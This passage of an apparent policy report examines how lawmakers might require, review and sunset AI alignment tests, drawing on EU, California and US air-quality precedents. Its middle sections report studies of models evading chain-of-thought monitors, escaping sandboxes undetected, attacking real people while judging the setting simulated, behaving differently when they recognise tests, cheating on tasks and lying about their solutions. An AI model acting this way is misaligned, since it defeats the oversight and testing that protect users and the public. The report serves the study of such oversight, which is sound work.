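| Dangerous models flagged | 16 | 6 |
| Sound models flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Dangerous share of flagged models | 25% | 11% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 4 | 14 |
| Dangerous share of passing models | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Without any test, 2% of releases are dangerous. The 80% test cuts that to 0.4% among the models that pass, which is a good reason to require it. But three out of four flagged models are sound, so a flag should require the company to investigate, not automatically bar the release. An automatic bar would block 49 sound models to stop 16 dangerous ones, which would be justified only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about three times as much harm as blocking a sound one. That is true of some dangers, but probably not of a mild fault such as flattery.

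Blocking models would be easier to defend with a second stage. Suppose every flagged model goes to a slower audit, which classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the sound ones as dangerous. The regulator would then block about 14 dangerous models and 5 sound ones. This assumes that the audit's errors are independent of the test's. If both stages tend to get the same models wrong, these figures would be off, so somebody would have to measure the error rates of the two stages together.

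The 30% test justifies only a disclosure requirement. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 1.5%, so a company should get almost no credit for passing. A flag is more informative, because a flagged model is more than five times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. A regulator who suspends an unreliable test should therefore stop accepting passes as proof but keep the duty to investigate flags.

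An incident during AISI's testing supports this distinction. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the setting is artificial.

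The fall from 80% to 30% would be hard to notice from ordinary results, because the total number of flags drops from 65 to 55, which could easily be chance. To detect the fall, a regulator would have to repeat the trial with planted failures on each new generation of models.

### Monitoring in 2026

Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an AI agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem before acting. A law could require such monitoring, so its reliability matters. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

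AISI measured how much reasoning models can do without writing it down where a monitor could read it, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set, but it is the kind of outside check that a legal requirement should rest on. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

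AISI told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

In a third experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that strengthening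 a weak sandbox, so that a model needs complicated actions to escape, would help more than improving its monitor. A stronger sandbox is also easier for an inspector to check.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up. The measures concern what a model could hide and don't show that it is hiding anything.

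The evidence went out of date quickly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By the autumn, The Stack reported, it was releasing Astra with a warning of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. A regulator who had relied on the March finding to let companies treat clean reasoning text as proof of good behaviour would have had to reverse the decision within the year.

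AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal. The evidence therefore supports a duty to monitor and to publish how often the monitor misses planted misbehaviour. It doesn't yet support a pass mark, since AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

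### Models that recognise the test

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic used a stricter measure. Its investigators looked at the model's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the threshold on this measure, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The 96% and 43% figures measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. A regulator would most want to know how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of either.

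A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a programming task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53% respectively. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is easy to repeat. To help judge whether a test is reliable, companies could run it with and without such a line and disclose both results.

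A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always improve its results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated changed little, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made its decisions much better or worse, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. In the example of 1,000 releases, an error of this kind would cause more false alarms rather than hide dangerous models. Only the developer has the records of real use needed to measure the gap, which is another reason to start with disclosure.

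Some evaluators have already stopped relying on these tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Chinese models also went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models do within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

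### Evidence of progress

Some methods have improved. Anwar and colleagues further trained the small model that hid its cheating, rewarding it when its written reasoning carried information about its final answer. They gave it no feedback from the monitor, so it had no particular monitor to learn to evade. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated on 26.6% of tasks instead of 86.3%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 tasks in 100 to about 17, a large improvement. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and the researchers had induced the fault themselves in a model far smaller than the leading ones.

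Companies have also made it harder for users to defeat their models' safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. A regulator could set a minimum number of expert hours needed to jailbreak a model sooner than it could set a score for alignment, because the model is not the adversary in this test and the testers can see whether an attack worked.

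Falling rates of misbehaviour are hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice saw the same on a benchmark of tempting tasks, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model about 30%. But Fable 5.2 lied about its solutions and exploited weak graders about as often as the next-best model. The improvement may be real, or it may partly reflect models getting better at spotting which tasks are traps. Until somebody can tell these apart, companies can publish lower cheating rates, but the law should not reward them.

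### The readiness trigger that the EU dropped

Legislators have tried once to delay AI duties until the necessary tools existed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models, should start only after it had confirmed that adequate support, such as harmonised standards or guidelines, was available. Companies would then have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Without that confirmation, the duties would have started anyway, in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

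In its published proposal, the European Commission argued that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that imposing the duties anyway would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. It prepared no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. That was a strange claim about the trigger, since a fixed date was an obvious alternative and legislators eventually chose it.

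Member states objected within weeks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, describes an internal document in which governments complained of unclear criteria, poor predictability and too small a role for national authorities. Some supporters of a delay also had concerns, and others asked what would happen if the tools were still not ready under the new timetable.

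The final law, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates. Companies now know when the duties start, but the public loses the chance of an earlier start if the standards arrive early. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels has only given itself more time. People who want a stricter Act could make the same complaint. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce duties that companies don't know how to meet or postpone them a second time.

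A trigger avoids that choice by tying the start of a duty to a fact. It also means legislators don't have to guess years ahead how fast a field will move. But it gives companies a reason to delay, because they help write European standards and every month without a standard would have been a month without the duty. The backstop dates reduced this incentive but did not remove it.

The trigger's main defect, for anyone who wants to copy it, was that it had the Commission check whether support was available, not whether a method worked. A harmonised standard could satisfy the trigger just by existing, even if it recommended a test that misses 70% of dangerous models. The trigger could also only start the duties, with no way to suspend a method that later failed.

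A rule could set numerical criteria for when an alignment test becomes mandatory. It might require a trial on at least 200 planted failures of several kinds, a detection rate above 75%, false alarms below 5%, and similar results from two outside groups. The test would stop being mandatory if a later trial fell short of those figures. Companies could anticipate the duty by following the published results, which would answer the complaint about predictability. The criteria would not settle who judges the trials, and a fixed backstop date would still be necessary because companies control access to the models.

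### Requiring more than companies can yet do

If regulators wait for evidence that a method works before requiring it, companies have less reason to develop it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 took the opposite approach. Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% by the 1975 model year, without knowing how they would do it. The carmakers protested that it was impossible and won a delay. But most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, and the industry met the original limits for those two pollutants in the early 1980s. That was several years late, but probably much sooner than it would have happened without the law.

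California had less success with electric cars. In 1990 it ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. An expert panel reported in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready in time, and the next year the state dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. Companies that had invested in expectation of the rule lost money, while those that had resisted it did not. Regulators who abandon an ambitious deadline make the next one less credible.

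In both cases the regulator could measure the result, by putting a probe in a tailpipe or counting electric cars, without understanding how the engineers had achieved it. The same approach would suit the parts of AI safety that outsiders can measure, such as how long experts need to defeat a safeguard or whether a model can get out of a standard sandbox.

A requirement would be riskier for monitorability, although the need for one may be greater there. Improvements to the base model make a developer's models more capable but also harder to monitor, so competition works against oversight. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A legislature that agreed could ban, from a fixed date, any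 new model that is harder to monitor than the one it replaces.

Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that developers could find ways to comply if they had to. But the rule would need a measure of monitorability that a company couldn't satisfy by training its model to write reasoning that merely looks informative. Their training method discourages this, but they say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning text.

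## Scheduling reviews that lead to a decision

Whatever criteria a legislature sets for requiring an alignment test, someone has to reapply them as models and methods change. A review clause gives that job to a named authority and sets a date or regular interval for it. The authority must review the rule but need not change it, and the old rule stays in force if the authority misses the date or recommends no change.

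Scheduling the look is still useful. An agency with few staff and new rules to write will seldom go back to an old one unless it has to. A fixed date also tells researchers when regulators will want their results. How often a review leads to a decision depends on choices that drafters can make in advance:

| Choice | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Several years, whatever happens in between | Matched to how fast the method changes, with an early review if a trial shows that it has failed |
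| Scope | Only which companies the duty covers | Also what they must do and what proof the regulator accepts |
| Reviewer | The regulator alone | An independent body judges the evidence and the regulator decides |
| Publication | Findings go to other officials | The authority publishes its findings and the evidence behind them |
| Result | A proposal "where appropriate" | By a fixed date, a change to the rule or reasons for leaving it alone |
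| Enforcement | Nobody can sue over a missed deadline | Outsiders can ask a court to order the review |

Short intervals between reviews have drawbacks. Reviewers will find little to report if no one has experience with a rule yet, and companies may delay spending on a requirement that could change within a year. These drawbacks are smaller for alignment tests, because developers release several models a year and each release produces new evidence about whether the tests still work.

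### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main review duties in one provision. The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the text, sets out this schedule for the Commission:

- Every year, it must assess whether to amend the list of banned practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III.
- By 2 August 2028, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether more systems need transparency measures, and how to make supervision more effective. It must also evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
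- By 2 August 2029, it must report on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
- By 2 August 2031, it must report on how enforcement has worked.

The first 2028 report and the 2029 report are each due again every four years. The yearly review continues for as long as the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

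The yearly review does not cover Article 55 or any other duty on general-purpose models. The first scheduled review that must cover them is due in 2029, four years after the duties began to apply. Article 112 mentions general-purpose models by name only once, in a paragraph about standards for developing them with less energy. The 2028 evaluation of the AI Office could show that it has too few people to judge alignment tests, but it does not have to cover whether Article 55 requires the right tests. Before 2029, for example, nobody has to consider whether companies should test a model for misalignment before their own staff start using it.

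Open wording may explain the omission. Article 5 and Annex III list particular uses of AI, so they noticeably go out of date, whereas a duty to follow the state of the art is supposed to stay current without amendment. The Commission can also act without a scheduled review. It can change the compute threshold by delegated act, it plans to review the Code of Practice by July 2027, and Article 112 requires it to propose amendments "if necessary" in light of new technology. But the Commission judges whether an amendment is necessary, and it doesn't have to explain a decision not to propose one.

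Parliament, the Council or a member state can sue the Commission for missing a deadline in EU law, but companies and citizens rarely can. A 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, told the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date and Sweden sued. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. The court could easily see the failure because the law required a definite product. It would struggle to judge whether the Commission had properly "assessed the need" for an amendment.

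### The first yearly review

The European Commission adopted its first review under Article 112 of the AI Act on 20 May 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the wording suggests that the first review was due within a year, which would make it more than nine months late. *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on talks with member states in May and June 2025, a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, and a database of AI incidents.

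The database was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses AI to collect reports of harm, mostly from the news, and it listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half because they fell outside the Act or because other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection, covered them sufficiently. About another 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the yearly review does not cover. The Commission also excluded hypothetical risks and incidents that the Act's transparency rules are likely to address. That left about 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, to examine more closely. Around two-thirds of these concerned banned practices or similar ones, and the rest concerned high-risk uses.

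The entries were only short summaries, so the Commission could not classify some of them. It described most of its results in phrases such as "a considerable number", so readers can't tell how many incidents revealed a gap in the law. A review of alignment tests would need better records than news reports, because the news would not cover a model that successfully deceived its testers.

Most member states at the meeting saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They considered it too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. Many also thought it too early to judge the high-risk list, because the duties attached to it did not apply yet. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover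 the risk sufficiently but said it would monitor the issue.

The public consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who left the relevant question blank as satisfied with the existing lists, which probably overstates the support for them.

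The clearest gap concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Article 5 already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The Commission concluded that these bans did not cover such image generators because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It called this "a potential regulatory gap" to analyse further but did not propose an amendment.

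### How the new bans became law

Parliament and the Council had agreed to close this gap 13 days before the Commission adopted its review. The Commission could have started the process itself. Several respondents to its consultation had raised the issue of AI-generated nude images by July 2025, but the Digital Omnibus it proposed in November contained no ban on them, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*.

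Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created sexual images of real people with it. DW reported that the EU's ban on such uses of AI was partly a response to these incidents. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position on 13 March, and a lead negotiator for the European Parliament later called it a key part of Parliament's mandate. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The European Commission welcomed the deal the same day in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

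The next table compares the review with the legislation. The later dates come from the European Parliament's adopted position (2026) and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus.

| Track | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Last incident considered, 31 May 2025 | End of consultation, 18 July 2025 | 48 |
| Review | End of consultation | Commission adopts the review, 20 May 2026 | 306 |
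| Legislation | Council's position, 13 March 2026 | Political agreement, 7 May | 55 |
| Legislation | Political agreement | Parliament's vote, 16 June | 40 |
| Legislation | Parliament's vote | Entry into force, 27 July | 41 |
| Legislation | Entry into force | Bans start to apply, 2 December | 128 |

The review took 354 days and changed nothing. The legislation took 264 days, almost half of which gave companies time to adapt, but the legislators started with a bill already under negotiation. The Omnibus took 378 days from the Commission's proposal to the start of the bans. If the Commission had waited for its review and proposed the bans on 20 May 2026, the same pace would have brought them into effect in early June 2027, two years after the last incident the reviewers considered. A recital in the Omnibus mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review, but it justifies the bans by "technological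 and societal developments" and does not cite the Commission's findings.

Legislators acted quickly on nude images because the harm was visible, the victims could complain, and few people would defend the practice. They are unlikely to face the same pressure over alignment, because a test that has stopped working may cause no scandal until a model does serious damage. Scheduled reviews therefore matter more for alignment tests, but the Act's yearly review covers the images and not the tests.

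### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 has a yearly review too, but only of three definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the provision, which requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions set the law's compute and revenue thresholds, so the review can affect which companies the law covers but not what they must do.

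The department has to take account of similar thresholds elsewhere and of comments from industry, academics and others. It should also prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company determine before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favour measures such as training compute over anything that depends on a model's behaviour, which nobody can know before training.

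The department reviewed only comments received before 1 June 2026, so members of the public had to comment before AISI's test in July, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. The department can still take later events into account. The first report had not appeared by August, when the state's tracker, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the January deadline and no filing.

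The department cannot change the definitions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power and replaced it with the yearly report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Any update therefore needs a new law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. The provision does not require the legislature to act on the recommendations or reply to them.

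*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and public bodies check those disclosures. The yearly review makes poor use of that evidence, because even if a company disclosed that a common alignment test had failed, the review could lead only to a recommendation about definitions.

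Separately from California's scheduled review, Governor Gavin Newsom convened experts by executive order, and in November 2026 a state agency published recommendations it had developed with their advice. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The governor's office linked the announcement to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. As in the EU, incidents prompted broader proposals than the scheduled review was designed to produce.

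### Five-year reviews of US air quality standards

The US Clean Air Act has a much stronger review clause. Besides the limits on toxic emissions, which the agency reviews every eight years, the Act has the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a maximum outdoor concentration for each of six common pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and fine particles. Amendments in 1977 required the EPA to review these standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to make whatever revisions are "appropriate".

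McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe how the EPA reviews its pollution limits. Staff in the agency's research office summarise all the available science on a pollutant's health effects. A committee of outside specialists then checks the summary, which keeps the scientific judgement somewhat separate from the office that runs the pollution programme. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after this check, and the head of the agency decides.

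The EPA has fallen well short of the five-year schedule, as its decisions on particles show:

| Year | Decision on particles | Years since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Replaced the limit on all suspended particles with one on particles under 10 micrometres | 16 |
| 1997 | Added limits on particles under 2.5 micrometres | 10 |
| 2006 | Cut the daily limit for these fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre | 9 |
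| 2012 | Cut their yearly limit from 15 to 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | Changed nothing | 8 |
| 2024 | Cut the yearly limit from 12 to 9 | 4 |

The last gap is short because a new administration reconsidered the 2020 decision. McCray and colleagues report that the EPA began several reviews only after lawsuits had led to court orders. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens and organisations sue the agency when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. The American Lung Association did so in 1993, when the particle review was overdue, and a federal court in Arizona set the deadline that led to the 1997 limits.

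A court can order the EPA to finish a review and can reject a poor explanation of the result, but it cannot choose the result. In 1996 the agency decided not to limit short bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can make breathing difficult for people with asthma. The American Lung Association sued again, and in 1998 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately explained why the bursts were not a public health problem. The EPA adopted a one-hour limit in 2010, twelve years after the ruling. An obligation to act or explain can therefore lead to a change, but that wait would be far too long for an AI rule. A drafter could shorten it by giving the regulator a fixed time, such as 90 days, to respond after a court rejects its reasons.

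Despite the delays, the reviews have changed what the EPA measures as well as how much it allows. Early policy targeted visible black smoke, but later studies showed that much smaller particles were more strongly associated with illness. McCray and colleagues doubt that the EPA would have changed its measure as readily without the required reviews, although this can't be tested. They also note that some reviews relaxed a standard. A review of alignment tests likewise needs the freedom to change or relax a requirement, because it may find that a test is measuring the wrong thing.

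Congress also gave the EPA more money for research on particle pollution than the agency had asked for, and the National Academy of Sciences helped plan a ten-year programme on the questions that the next reviews would have to answer. An AI law could likewise fund trials of alignment tests, timed to finish a few months before each review. Without that money, the reviewers would have to rely on whatever the developers chose to publish.

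### How rarely regulators plan to revise their rules

McCray and colleagues use the term "planned adaptation" for a programme that commits in advance to reviewing a rule and works to produce new evidence for that review. They looked for examples among US federal programmes, mostly in environment, health and safety, and kept five of the 32 initiatives that reportedly involved scheduled revision: the air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and separate nutrition guidelines for people and animals.

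More than half of the 32 failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried out the plan or that it involved substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, officials had changed rules without gathering new evidence. Several programmes gathered evidence without changing rules. The national highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

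General orders to review all existing rules did no better. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all gave agencies such orders, but only Bush's order of 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did. An economist who had advised on that effort later wrote that it was hard to identify specific changes that resulted. This experience favours a clause that names the test and the date of a review over one that tells a regulator to keep all its AI rules under review.

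The survey is preliminary and stops in 2009. McCray and colleagues found many of their cases by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so five out of 32 is not a reliable rate. But they probably missed few large programmes, and they found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted a scheme for correcting its own rules. In the clearest cases, Congress or other outsiders imposed the scheme. Officials told them that frequent changes make a rule harder to enforce and an agency look weak, and that small budgets leave no money for reviewing old rules. McCray and colleagues also speculate that companies prefer a stable rule to a better one, and that campaigners fear each reopening could weaken a rule. If so, drafters can't expect either side to ask for a review clause, and the legislature will have to put it in the original law.

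All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

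The board keeps investigators ready and opens an inquiry after each accident, rather than following a review calendar. An AI law could combine this approach with fixed dates, so that the regulator reviews each required alignment test once a year and whenever an outside group shows that models can evade it. The yearly review would ensure that the regulator checks the test even when no failure has come to light.

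### Getting lessons from testers to rule-makers

The quality of a review depends on the information it receives. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common structure for sharing what people learn while applying the AI Act. The structure is named after its five steps. Testers turn a legal requirement into something they can test (map), run the test (assess) and share the results in a form that others can compare (report). Regulators and others pool the lessons (learn), and whoever is responsible revises the test, the guidance or the law (adapt). The cycle then starts again.

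Buscemi and colleagues tried this structure on a customer-service chatbot at a bank in Luxembourg. They planned to check for bias against seven groups of customers, and expanded the list to eleven after a workshop with customer-facing staff. They ran thousands of tests in English, French and German and found no overt discrimination. But the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests that mentioned particular communities while accepting similar requests about others, so the bank decided to adjust it. Other companies with similar filters probably have the same problem, but the finding stayed within the bank because the Act requires formal reports mainly of serious incidents.

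In a second pilot, a start-up tested its software in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The start-up had to pay for all the computing, which limited how many tests it could run. The organisers intended to refer the problem to the AI Office, since a sandbox that only rich companies can afford to use fully will produce unrepresentative evidence.

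Acting on lessons can also be slow. Buscemi and colleagues estimate that a company can change its testing in days or weeks and a national authority can issue guidance in months, but that changing European standards or the Act itself takes years. Their structure makes this gap easier to see but doesn't shorten it. They acknowledge that the pilots show only that MARLA can describe such cases, not that using it improved the results. The structure also leaves the hardest step, choosing a test that captures a legal requirement, to the people doing the work. One of the co-authors works at the AI Office, so the proposal may have a better chance than most of reaching people who could use it.

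The most useful idea for alignment is to record what testers learn about a test method separately from whether the model passed. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly, so they could report these lessons without going through a national authority. A review clause could require every developer to tell the Office which of its alignment tests had stopped working and how it found out. Few companies would volunteer this, because a test that no longer works casts doubt on every model that passed it.

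## Setting expiry dates

If nobody acts on a review, the old rule stays in force. A sunset provision reverses this default by ending a rule, exemption or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, because a legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. But blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, so people who are content with the default have a large advantage.

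### Four things that can expire

A drafter can put an expiry date on a safety duty, on an exemption from it, on a regulator's power to change it, or on a ban on other governments making their own rules.

| What expires | Example | If nobody acts | Who usually gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty | Developers must run a certain alignment test until 2030 | Developers may stop testing | Developers |
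| An exemption | Developers of older models need not run the test until 2030 | They must start | People who want more testing |
| The power to change the duty | The regulator may revise the list of required tests until 2030 | The last list stays in force | Whoever prefers the last list |
| A ban on other governments' rules | US states may not regulate AI development until 2030 | States may regulate again | States and people who want stricter rules |

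In 1994 the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress did not act and the ban lapsed in 2004, so opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. Under the EU AI Act, inaction by legislators would instead tighten the rules, because the temporary exemption for older models ends in August 2027 unless they change it.

The effect of an expiring power is harder to predict. If the Commission lost its power to change the compute threshold, the figure would stay at 10^25 FLOP while training runs grew. More companies would face the heaviest duties each year, so the industry would probably want the power renewed. But if a regulator lost the power to revise a list of tests, companies could keep running the same tests, including any that models had learned to recognise.

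Companies sometimes want a duty to stay in force. In 1980 Florida let its regulation of trucking firms expire, although the state's trucking association lobbied hard to keep it. The rules had benefited existing firms by controlling prices and the entry of new competitors. A large AI developer might similarly support renewing a testing duty that smaller rivals could hardly afford.

### A 30 per cent chance of renewal

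Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of passing a renewal before the expiry date. If the duty itself is set to expire, it has a 30% chance of surviving. If an exemption from the duty is set to expire instead, the exempt companies have a 70% chance of coming under the duty. The 40-point difference comes entirely from the drafting. With a 10% chance of renewal, the figures would be 10% and 90%, so the choice of what expires matters most where legislators rarely agree.

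In practice, legislators often put renewals into a large bill that has to pass, such as a budget, which might raise the chance of renewal to 80%. Any expiring provision is then likely to survive, whether it is a duty or an exemption. Because legislators are voting mainly on the budget, few of them will ask whether an alignment test still works.

Companies will also lobby as the expiry date approaches. Gersen explains that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to pay for a repeal campaign in its second year, since they can block its renewal more cheaply in the third. People treat a ten-year law as if it were permanent until its expiry is near. Suppose lobbying cut the chance of renewing the duty to 15% and raised the chance of extending the exemption to 45%. The gap between the duty's 15% chance of surviving and the exemption's 55% chance of ending would still be 40 points, but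 the public would be worse off under either design.

Short extensions give a duty more expiry dates, and it can lapse at each one. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, a duty that needs five in a row has about a one-in-three chance of surviving them all. Legislators may not mind this. Interest groups should pay less for a temporary law than for a permanent one, as Gersen points out, but a series of short deals could be worth more to legislators in total.

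| Assumption (invented figures) | Expiring duty still applies | Expiring exemption has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of renewal | 30% | 70% |
| Renewal inside a bill that has to pass (80%) | 80% | 20% |
| Lobbying (15% for the duty, 45% for the exemption) | 15% | 55% |
| Five renewals in a row, 80% each | 33% | 67% |

### Sunset laws in the American states

Expiry dates have been tried most widely on government bodies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* explains that these laws usually combine a threat to end an agency automatically with a procedure for reviewing its performance first. Most of the laws followed a model from Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, and set an expiry date every four to twelve years. Members of Congress introduced over 70 sunset bills in 1975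 and 1976 alone, but Congress never passed a general scheme.

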